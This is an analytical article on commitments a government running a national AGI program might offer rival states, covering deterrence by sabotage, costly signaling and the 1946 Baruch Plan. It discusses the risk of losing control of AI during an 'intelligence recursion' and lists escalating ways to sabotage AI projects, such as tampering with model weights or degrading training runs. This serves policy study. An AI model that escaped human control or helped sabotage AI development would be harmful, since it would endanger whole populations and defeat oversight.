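# Assurances to Rival States as Conditions of a National AGI Program

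## What a national AGI program is and why rivals would fear one

A national AGI program is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a government owns, directs or controls through contracts. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built AGI well before others might gain a great deal of power over them. Its rivals know this, so they may race the program, sabotage it or attack it. Some advocates therefore want such a program to come with assurances, meaning commitments to rival states that they will not suffer harm, or will gain something, if they hold back. Most American writing on the subject is about a US program and a worried China, though the reasoning applies nearly as well with the two countries swapped.

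Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes within one sentence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, defines AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could match an ordinary accountant, programmer and chemist and still fall far short of that. The addition is closer to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival has reason to care about the difference because AGI would give a country an enormous new workforce, while superintelligence might give it weapons that nobody else can counter.

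### From state ownership to contracts

In the most literal kind of national program, the state owns the laboratories. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* in October 2026, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. In a looser kind, the companies keep their names and shareholders, and the government steers them with money, security rules and priority access to supplies. The two best-known American versions are of the looser kind.

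In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, first among its proposals to Congress, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The Commission urged Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the program to have a "DX rating", the top priority in the Pentagon's allocation system, which requires suppliers to fill its orders before those of other customers. The stated goal was American leadership in AGI, and the recommendation included no commitment to China about how the United States would use the result.

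Hendrycks and colleagues describe this plan as a compound in the desert with the declared aim of a "strategic monopoly" over the world. The Commission's recommendation includes neither the compound nor the monopoly. But if American readers take a call to race as a call to dominate, Beijing is unlikely to read it more charitably.

The other version is a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thinks literal nationalization is possible but expects something smoother, like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His reasons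 are that startups cannot keep Chinese spies out, that no country will let a chief executive command such a weapon, and that somebody has to make hard safety decisions quickly. He writes that his main claim is descriptive, though he plainly thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has announced a single national project to build AGI, and private laboratories lead the field. The closest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy runs. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. A government could reach that goal without building AGI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI,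 Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium in AI tools and credits for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI.

The language used to describe the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is more alarming than the work itself. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 first-year projects and presents the newest as work on "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". President Trump has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", so the phrase does not mean that anyone in the department is building a superintelligence. But the department's *Artificial Intelligence* page also describes Genesis as "marshalling the full resources of our nation to secure technological leadership", and a foreign analyst could reasonably wonder whether a superintelligence is the goal.

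On October 4, 2026, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members, and says its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers it would have. On that description, it is a committee that does not build anything. A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. These arrangements are still well short of what Aschenbrenner forecast, although the date he set has not passed.

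The Commission seems to have moved on from the idea of an AGI program. It published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* in November. According to Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI recommendations concern security reviews for Chinese models and conditions on chip exports to China, and none calls for an AGI program.

China has not announced an AGI project either, but the state does back its developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state policy and capital support the Chinese strategy of releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. It is hard to judge from abroad how much the state directs the developers it funds. More generally, when a state controls developers through contracts, a rival cannot easily tell a subsidized industry from a national program. The lack of an announcement does not rule out a secret program. Aschenbrenner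 notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

### What a rival would fear

The most obvious fear is military defeat, and Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its enemies without disabling their nuclear deterrent, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a strategic monopoly could also defeat that deterrent, by using AI to find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry it or to make missile defense work. Its lead would then be decisive, meaning so large that rivals could no longer resist or punish it.

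If a national AGI program left rivals unable to fight back, the state running it would hardly need to use force. Rivals would have to accept its terms on trade, territory or their own weapons, so even a rival that thinks war unlikely would worry about coercion.

American strategy papers give less attention to the fear of interference in domestic politics, but Chinese leaders can find grounds for it in American writing. Aschenbrenner presents the race as one against "the authoritarian powers". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI can "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom". Amodei means this as a benefit to humanity, but the Chinese Communist Party could take it as a plan to end its rule.

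An accident could harm rival states even if the program had no hostile intent. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research that produces the next AIs. They imagine 10,000 copies of one artificial researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They write that losing control is the default outcome if people run this process at full speed. They compare this risk with the one the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test, which was at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials in an AI race might accept a risk above ten percent. People in the rival country would bear that risk too, without any say in it, and a promise of peaceful intentions would not reduce it.

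It is unclear whether these fears are reasonable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. The case for a decisive lead depends on the answer, but a defense ministry has to plan before it has one. Washington would be in the same position if the program were Chinese. In a summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's "very survival will be at stake".

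### Racing, theft, sabotage and attack

A frightened rival could build faster or steal the technology. Anyone who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model, and Aschenbrenner thinks the weights could become the top target of Chinese intelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress already rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. A rival could also go further and resort to sabotage or armed attack, both of which governments have contemplated before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

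*Superintelligence Strategy* bases deterrence on the threat of sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect a ruinous reply. A state that tries to build superintelligence may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and hold every other state at its mercy. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival would sooner disable the project than wait to see which happens. Since disabling a project is fairly easy, and every state can work this out in advance, no state should expect to complete such a project.

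The means form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders tamper with model weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs go wrong for innocent reasons too, which gives the saboteur cover.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling or power supply of data centers.
4. Missiles hit the data centers themselves.
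5. Hostilities spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this account, building data centers underground does not help much. An underground data center can take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and it is still vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the AI powers are already in the situation MAIM describes, whether they like it or not.

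The MAIM argument is convincing as a prediction that states would consider sabotage, but shakier as a recipe for stability. A nuclear power can wait until it detects an attack before it retaliates, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival's project finishes, on whatever intelligence it has. A state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and that belief may be wrong. With several private laboratories at the American frontier, a rival government might not know which of them to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible, which would leave only missile strikes as a deterrent.

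Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots. Even a strategy that relies on threats therefore needs some way for a state to show that its program is harmless.

### Five assurances and four positions

The assurances that advocates propose fall into five kinds:

1. The government declares what the program is for and what it will not do with it.
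2. It accepts limits on military use of the AI it builds.
3. It shares safety techniques with its rivals, to make an accident less likely on either side.
4. It pledges its rivals a share of the economic and social benefits.
5. It offers verification, so that rivals can check whether it keeps its commitments.

The assurances address different fears. Limits on military use address the fear of defeat and coercion, and shared safety techniques address the fear of an accident. No assurance covers interference in a rival's politics unless the program's declared purpose explicitly rules it out.

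People who favor building AGI while reassuring rivals point out that fear drives the dangerous responses. Reducing that fear would make both the program and the rival safer, and a government with no plans for conquest gives up little by saying so and accepting limits. However, a rival may not believe these assurances.

The Commission's recommendation fits a different view, that the United States should build and win first. Aschenbrenner makes the better argument for this view, which is that a project with a clear lead can use some of that time for extra safety testing, while a project only one month ahead cannot. He would pair the race with an offer to other states, including non-democracies, so he partly supports reassurance. But the race itself could antagonize rivals. In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the American project outpaces China and stays under control but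 produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

Deterrence appeals to people who distrust both promises between rivals and a race to AGI. It relies on a shared understanding that a bid for dominance will fail, so it doesn't need a treaty. But every state has to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack and hope that nobody misjudges.

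Others would not build AGI at all. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a government's promises about how it will use one are irrelevant, and some critics add that the race defeats its own purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want exactly the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Better verification would weaken the second argument. Other critics, such as the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), object to the government's role but not to the technology. Leaving the work to companies would do little to reassure a rival, since the American state could still take control of a superintelligence in a private Californian data center.

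### What the calls for pacing ask of rivals

In 2026 some employees of frontier AI companies asked for something else, the ability to slow down AI development while it continues. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171, including the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They want the option to buy time, and do not ask anyone to stop now. They acknowledge that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they name no rival state and request nothing from one. An international effort would be worth little without China, and the US-China dialogue of 2026 is an obvious place to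 raise the idea.

Amodei writes more bluntly in the September essay that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. Amodei mentions China mainly as a reason not to stop altogether. In Amodei's view, not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Bauschard disputes the essay's claim that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation. Frontier laboratories would face mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Such an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. The United States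 could wait two or three months on its own as long as its lead was longer than that, but a deeper slowdown would need China's agreement.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The country behind would see a freeze as defeat, even if the leader saw it as prudent. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a mutual deal.

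## What makes an assurance believable

Salib's threat to throttle China's AI progress would achieve little if Beijing expected the throttling to continue after it agreed to a deal. A threat gives a rival a reason to comply only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe, so every threat needs an assurance. Strategists worked out much of this theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and most of it carries over to AGI.

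A threat takes effect if the rival defies it, whereas an assurance takes effect if the rival holds back. Washington would be making a threat if it promised sanctions in response to sabotage of American data centers. It would be giving an assurance if it promised not to use AGI to hunt Chinese missile submarines as long as China held back. The assurance becomes a guarantee when someone also takes on a duty to act if Washington breaks its word. For example, other states might agree in advance to impose sanctions. A treaty can contain any of these commitments, but governments also make them in speeches, statutes and private letters.

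### The promise inside a threat

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener can also count on "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling admits that one of his own threats failed this way at home. One child was starting to behave for fear of making him angry when another pointed out that he was already angry.

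Between armed states, the same mistake can start a war. Schelling writes that an enemy that expects an attack anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly. A government that threatens to punish sabotage of its AGI program, but leaves its rivals convinced that the program will ruin them, therefore gives them a reason to sabotage it early. *Against racing to AGI* similarly describes preventive war as especially plausible if a state cannot credibly commit in advance to not using AGI for domination.

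How hard an assurance is to believe depends on what the rival has to do in return. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make it act. In deterrence, an opponent that stays back sees the assurance kept for as long as nobody shoots. In compellence, an opponent that retreats a mile has to trust that no demand for a second mile will follow, and little except a long record of kept promises can show that. Asking China not to attack American data centers is deterrence, while asking it to slow its own laboratories is compellence, as is Salib's threat. A slowdown would also take years, and Schelling argues that when compliance takes time, the side making the threat needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or the ability to resume the pressure later.

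The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the promise of safety in return for compliance "coercive assurance". According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Pauly studies it through the nuclear histories of Iran, Libya, North Korea and South Africa because nuclear programs should be the hardest cases. Most of these countries wanted the bomb as protection against foreign threats, so disarming meant giving up that protection. A country with its own AGI project would be in much the same position, since that project might be its best defense against the program whose assurances it has to trust.

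### The security dilemma

Even a government with no hostile plans needs to reassure other states. Jervis (1978) explains why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that big could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Germany had to worry about this whatever the British intended.

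Officials often fail to notice the dilemma when they are in it. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and added a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection counted as evidence of guilt. An American official could just as easily conclude that only a hostile China would object to an American AGI program.

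Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Together they produce four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
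|---|---|---|
| Offense and defense look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can all be fairly secure |
| Offense and defense look different | No dilemma, but attacks may succeed; an aggressor's preparations give some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states buy defenses, and aggressors give themselves away |

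Beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. European leaders in 1914 thought offense had a large advantage, so each side hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then showed that defense was far stronger. Jervis thinks that if leaders had understood the weapons they already had, nobody would have had a reason to strike first.

An AGI program seems to belong in the top row. One model could help design both vaccines and cyberweapons, and a satellite photograph of the data center would not show which. Whether AI favors offense or defense is less clear, and *Against racing to AGI* treats the balance in cybersecurity as unknown. Some assurances could move a program into the bottom row by making a peaceful program look different from a hostile one. Jervis's nuclear precedent is the missile submarine, which can retaliate against cities but is not much use for destroying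 other missile submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's deterrent, and a state that wanted to show restraint could forgo research on finding enemy submarines. Leaving a capability out of an AGI program would be harder, because a general system may acquire it even if no one intends it to.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less optimistic about reassurance in the doubly stable world. When defense has the advantage, even greedy states are inclined to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. A peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense look different and neither has the advantage. If so, safe reassurance has always been rare,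 and AGI does not appear to meet these conditions.

A rival's suspicion may also be justified. Jervis notes that British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Hostile governments give assurances too, so a rival needs some way to tell sincere assurances from false ones.

### How much a signal should change a rival's mind

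Suppose a rival is deciding whether to act against a national AGI program, perhaps by sabotage. If it acts, it loses 30 whether the program is peaceful or hostile. If it holds back, it loses nothing if the program is peaceful and 100 if it is hostile. If the rival puts the chance of peaceful intent at *p*, its expected loss from holding back is 100 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 30 only if *p* is above 70%. The rival starts at 50%, so it acts, because its expected loss from holding back is 50.

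Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that the government behind an AGI program is hostile. If that government declares that its intentions are peaceful, the rival's estimate stays at 50%, because the government would say so in either case. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because it is no harder for a hostile government to make than for a peaceful one.

Next the government takes a practical step, such as closing a laboratory that works on tracking submarines. Suppose that 90% of peaceful programs and 20% of hostile ones would include such a step. Out of 100 programs of each kind, 90 peaceful and 20 hostile ones would include it, so a rival that sees the step raises its estimate that the program is peaceful to 90/110, or about 82%. Holding back now has an expected loss of 18, and the rival holds back. The step is a costly signal, an act that a peaceful sender is willing to take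 and a hostile one would rather avoid.

Refusing such a step is also informative. Only 10 peaceful programs would refuse, compared with 80 hostile ones, so a rival that sees a refusal should lower its estimate that the program is peaceful to about 11%. A peaceful government that declines a well-known test therefore looks more hostile than it did before anyone proposed the test.

The trouble is that a hostile government wants the rival to hold back even more than a peaceful one does. Once it knows which step works, it has a reason to take it:

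| Share of hostile programs that include the step | Rival's estimate of peaceful intent after seeing it | Expected cost of holding back | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 18 | Holds back |
| 39% | 70% | 30 | Could go either way |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | Acts |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | Acts |

In this example, the practical step stops working as a signal once about two in five hostile governments copy it. If they copy it as often as peaceful governments take it, it is no better a signal than the speech.

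The result also depends heavily on what the rival stands to lose. If it would lose 1,000 from a hostile program, it should hold back only when it is more than 97% confident that the program is not hostile, and a single step that raises its confidence to 82% is far from enough. Three equally informative steps would raise it to about 99%, but only if a hostile government decided on each one independently. A government trying to deceive its rival would more likely fake all three.

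If the loss from a hostile program were only 50, the rival would hold back at any estimate above 40%, so its starting estimate of 50% would be enough. Jervis similarly concludes that a state can make cooperation more likely by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. By the same logic, the United States has an interest in China's nuclear deterrent staying secure. If China could survive a hostile AGI program, it could wait to see whether the American one was hostile.

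### When imitation pays

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd later applied the idea to the end of the Cold War, arguing that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won American trust only through costly signals such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

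*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) lays out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. If both cooperate, a peaceful state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A state that exploits a cooperating partner gets 1 if it is peaceful and 2 if it is hostile, while the partner loses 1. If neither cooperates, both get 0. These payoffs apply to the second meeting. In the first, they are multiplied by some factor, so the stakes can be lower or higher.

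A hostile state can exploit its partner at the first meeting, or it can cooperate to win trust and exploit the partner later. If the stakes of the first meeting are very low, the hostile state will wait, and its cooperation will look the same as a peaceful state's. If the stakes are too high, even a peaceful state will be afraid to cooperate. Cooperation shows that a state is peaceful only in a range of stakes between these extremes, where peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones do not.

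With these payoffs, the range depends on how much the two sides trust each other at the start. If each gives the other a 25% chance of being peaceful, the first meeting has to matter between 50% and 100% as much as the second. If each gives the other a 10% chance, it has to matter between 20% and 25% as much. The range never closes completely, so Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first. But at low trust the range is so narrow that real governments, which cannot measure the stakes to within a few percent, could easily miss it.

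"Offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that signals of the right size exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory game. Signals helped peaceful players find each other and worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicts, but the effect was much smaller than the model implies. Many pairs of peaceful players still failed to cooperate, and, contrary to the model, low trust at the start did lasting damage. Defense ministries may reason more carefully than laboratory subjects, but they are unlikely to be more trusting.

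The usual advice is to build trust in small steps. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats, and adding inspections that warn of trouble. This works as long as the gain from cheating at any one step is small compared with the value of continued cooperation. AGI may break that condition, because if the last step is a decisive lead, every earlier step is trivial by comparison. In Kydd's model, a hostile state in that position cooperates and waits. A program's owner could therefore behave perfectly through years of minor exchanges without giving a rival much evidence of how it would act afterward.

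### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, typically because voters or legislators at home will punish them. They sink costs when they pay at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. A president who promised on television never to use AGI against another country's nuclear deterrent would be tying hands, provided that Americans would mind a broken promise. Building an expensive inspection center beside every large data center would sink costs.

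Sunk costs add more credibility to threats than to assurances. A state that pays to mobilize shows that it cares about the dispute. But a hostile government cares a great deal about looking peaceful, so it might pay for inspection centers as readily as a peaceful one would. To reassure a rival, the spending has to make aggression harder. Inspection centers do that only if inspectors use them and can see what matters, and those inspectors might also carry away secrets.

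Real measures often combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens next, and that mobilizing also improves its chances of winning a war. Leaders sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, where one act does both, but not in models that keep the mechanisms separate. Rivals should therefore not treat a measure's high cost as proof of sincerity.

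Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which a sender pays at the start but can later recover in part. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This is encouraging because governments dislike large irrecoverable expenses. As a reducible cost, an AGI program could deposit advanced chips with a neutral country, which would return them in stages as inspections went well. The yearly expense of hosting foreign inspectors would be an installment cost.

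Governments may not want to make binding commitments, though. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders keep their commitments flexible because they are so afraid of being dragged into the wrong war. Reiter disputes the picture of the Cold War held by Schelling and later scholars, who saw the small American garrison in West Berlin as a tripwire because its soldiers' deaths would force the United States to fight. Reiter's evidence concerns promises to fight. The danger in promising to leave a technology unused is instead that the state will need the forbidden capability in an emergency. Officials would probably want a way out of that promise too, so a rival that receives an assurance about AGI should check it for an escape clause.

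### Costly signals in AI

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. CSET is concerned that governments and companies competing to deploy increasingly capable systems will misread each other and escalate by accident. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes costly signals as pledges that bring political, reputational or monetary losses to anyone who backs down. That is close to what Fearon means by tying hands. A sunk cost does not quite fit the description, because the sender incurs it even if it keeps its word.

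The brief also raises a difficulty that nuclear strategists mostly did not face. Private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are based. A national program run through contractors would have the same problem. If a president renounced military uses of AGI while the chief executive of the main contractor promised shareholders more defense work, Beijing would have to decide which of them to believe.

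In a December 2023 op-ed, CSET's Owen Daniels used the same approach to discuss President Biden's executive order on AI. The op-ed, summarized in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), stresses the need for clear signals in AI policy. However clear that signal was, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term.

More recent work on AGI considers penalties as well as information. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. It finds few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Unlike a signal, a heavy enough penalty could make a hostile government behave as a peaceful one does, so the rival would no longer need to know which it was facing. But the penalty has to remain painful after the program succeeds, and sanctions might not deter a state with a decisive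 lead.

### Is an assurance "only signaling"?

A signal changes what the rival believes about the sender, while a commitment changes what the sender is able or willing to do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction, which scholars of international relations had often muddled. Skeptics confuse the two when they dismiss an assurance as "only signaling", as though a signal were an empty gesture.

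A signal can be valuable without binding anyone. If a government closes its submarine-tracking laboratory, and a hostile government would probably have kept it open, China learns something about the people currently in charge. The closure could raise China's estimate of the chance that they aren't hostile from 50% to 82%. That might prevent an attack this year, even though the next administration could reopen the laboratory.

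A binding promise also fails to reassure a rival that doesn't know about it. If a classified presidential order forbade the program's staff to work on disabling foreign nuclear forces, every official might obey it, but Beijing's estimate would stay at 50% because Beijing had never heard of the order. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Reiter says Schelling advised on, satirizes the same failure. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will retaliate automatically against any nuclear attack, but has not yet announced it when an American bomber sets out.

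The skeptics have a point when the rival needs protection for longer than evidence of good intentions stays informative. That evidence may be enough while the program is being built, but once the program succeeds, the state that owns it may have both the power and a reason to break its promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and evidence about today's leaders does not solve it.

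### Five questions for any assurance

A rival that wants to know how much an assurance is worth can ask five questions:

1. Would the leaders of a hostile program say the same? If they would, the assurance is cheap talk, however solemn the occasion. Specific promises do better than general ones if they rule out something that a hostile government would badly want.

2. Can the rival see a breach? A missile silo is visible from space. A government can misuse an AI system inside a building that looks no different afterwards.

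3. Would the rival see it in time? Jervis counts on early warning because an aggressor normally needs a good while to build offensive weapons. An aggressor with a finished AI system may need only to give it new instructions.

4. What would a breach cost the one who commits it? In the 1970s Ethiopia wanted guarantees that the neighboring French territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that Ethiopia already had the best possible guarantee in the railroad between them, which brought the territory revenue it could not do without. Few promises about AGI have a railroad behind them.

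5. Does the promise survive a change of government? Jervis observes that leaders, however sincere, cannot bind their successors. They can make a reversal slower, more public or more expensive, and a rival can judge an assurance by how much of that work its maker has done.

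## The Baruch Plan as a precedent

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The offer was called the Baruch Plan, after the financier who presented it to the United Nations. The Soviet Union did not accept it, and tested its own bomb three years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. Zaidi and Dafoe chose it because it is a rare case in which influential people inside a state with a monopoly on a powerful technology seriously considered giving up that monopoly. The idea came first from people building the technology, as did the 2026 calls for pacing AI.

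### Appeals from inside the program

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the bomb designers at Los Alamos, made the earliest appeal. In 1944, a year before the first test, he urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control, warning that an arms race would otherwise follow the war. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, he called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what, in which order countries would act, or what would happen to existing weapons.

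Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing it had gone well, but Roosevelt had a reputation for not contradicting people to their faces. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

Roosevelt and Churchill instead agreed that their two countries would keep collaborating on atomic energy after the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated this without hearing from the Americans who had studied the question. Days later, Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the basic science with everyone and keep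 only manufacturing and military details secret.

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. The Franck Report also argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust a later American proposal to abolish such weapons. It suggested demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, with foreign observers present. This would have signaled American intentions, because the United States would have passed up a military advantage that a state bent on atomic dominance would have taken. But a panel of four leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

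Stimson had far more power than the scientists, and he changed his mind more than once. In late 1944 he wanted something substantial from the Soviet Union in return for atomic information, such as a more liberal Soviet government. In July 1945 he still doubted that the United States could safely share anything until the Soviet Union put its promised constitution into effect. By September he had concluded that demanding such reforms would be self-defeating because it would cause so much resentment.

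*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed approaching Moscow directly after consulting Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two countries agreed to do the same. It would impound the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one unless all three consented. The three countries might also share the commercial benefits of atomic power. Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and that it might help the Soviets get a bomb a little sooner. He thought it riskier to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would make the Soviets more suspicious and drive them to work harder on their own bomb. He cared less about whether they took four years or twenty to build one than about whether they would be willing partners by then.

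The memorandum is best known for Stimson's remark that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Trust may have that effect on some people, but a hostile government would also have welcomed it, and Stimson did not specify any safeguards or penalties. When he presented the idea to the cabinet, shortly before he retired, some of those present thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made it easier for Stimson to back a risky policy, and suggest that reformers look for officials who are about to leave office.

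Truman publicly committed the United States to international control that October, but he never made the direct approach to the Soviets that Stimson had proposed. He first worked out a joint declaration with Britain and Canada, and the question then went to a new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Stimson had warned against this route because he expected the Soviets to ignore any scheme that came out of a debate among many small countries.

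### Why the planners preferred ownership to inspection

To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) sets out their plan for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the plants that turn the ore into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under license, such as medical research and some kinds of power generation.

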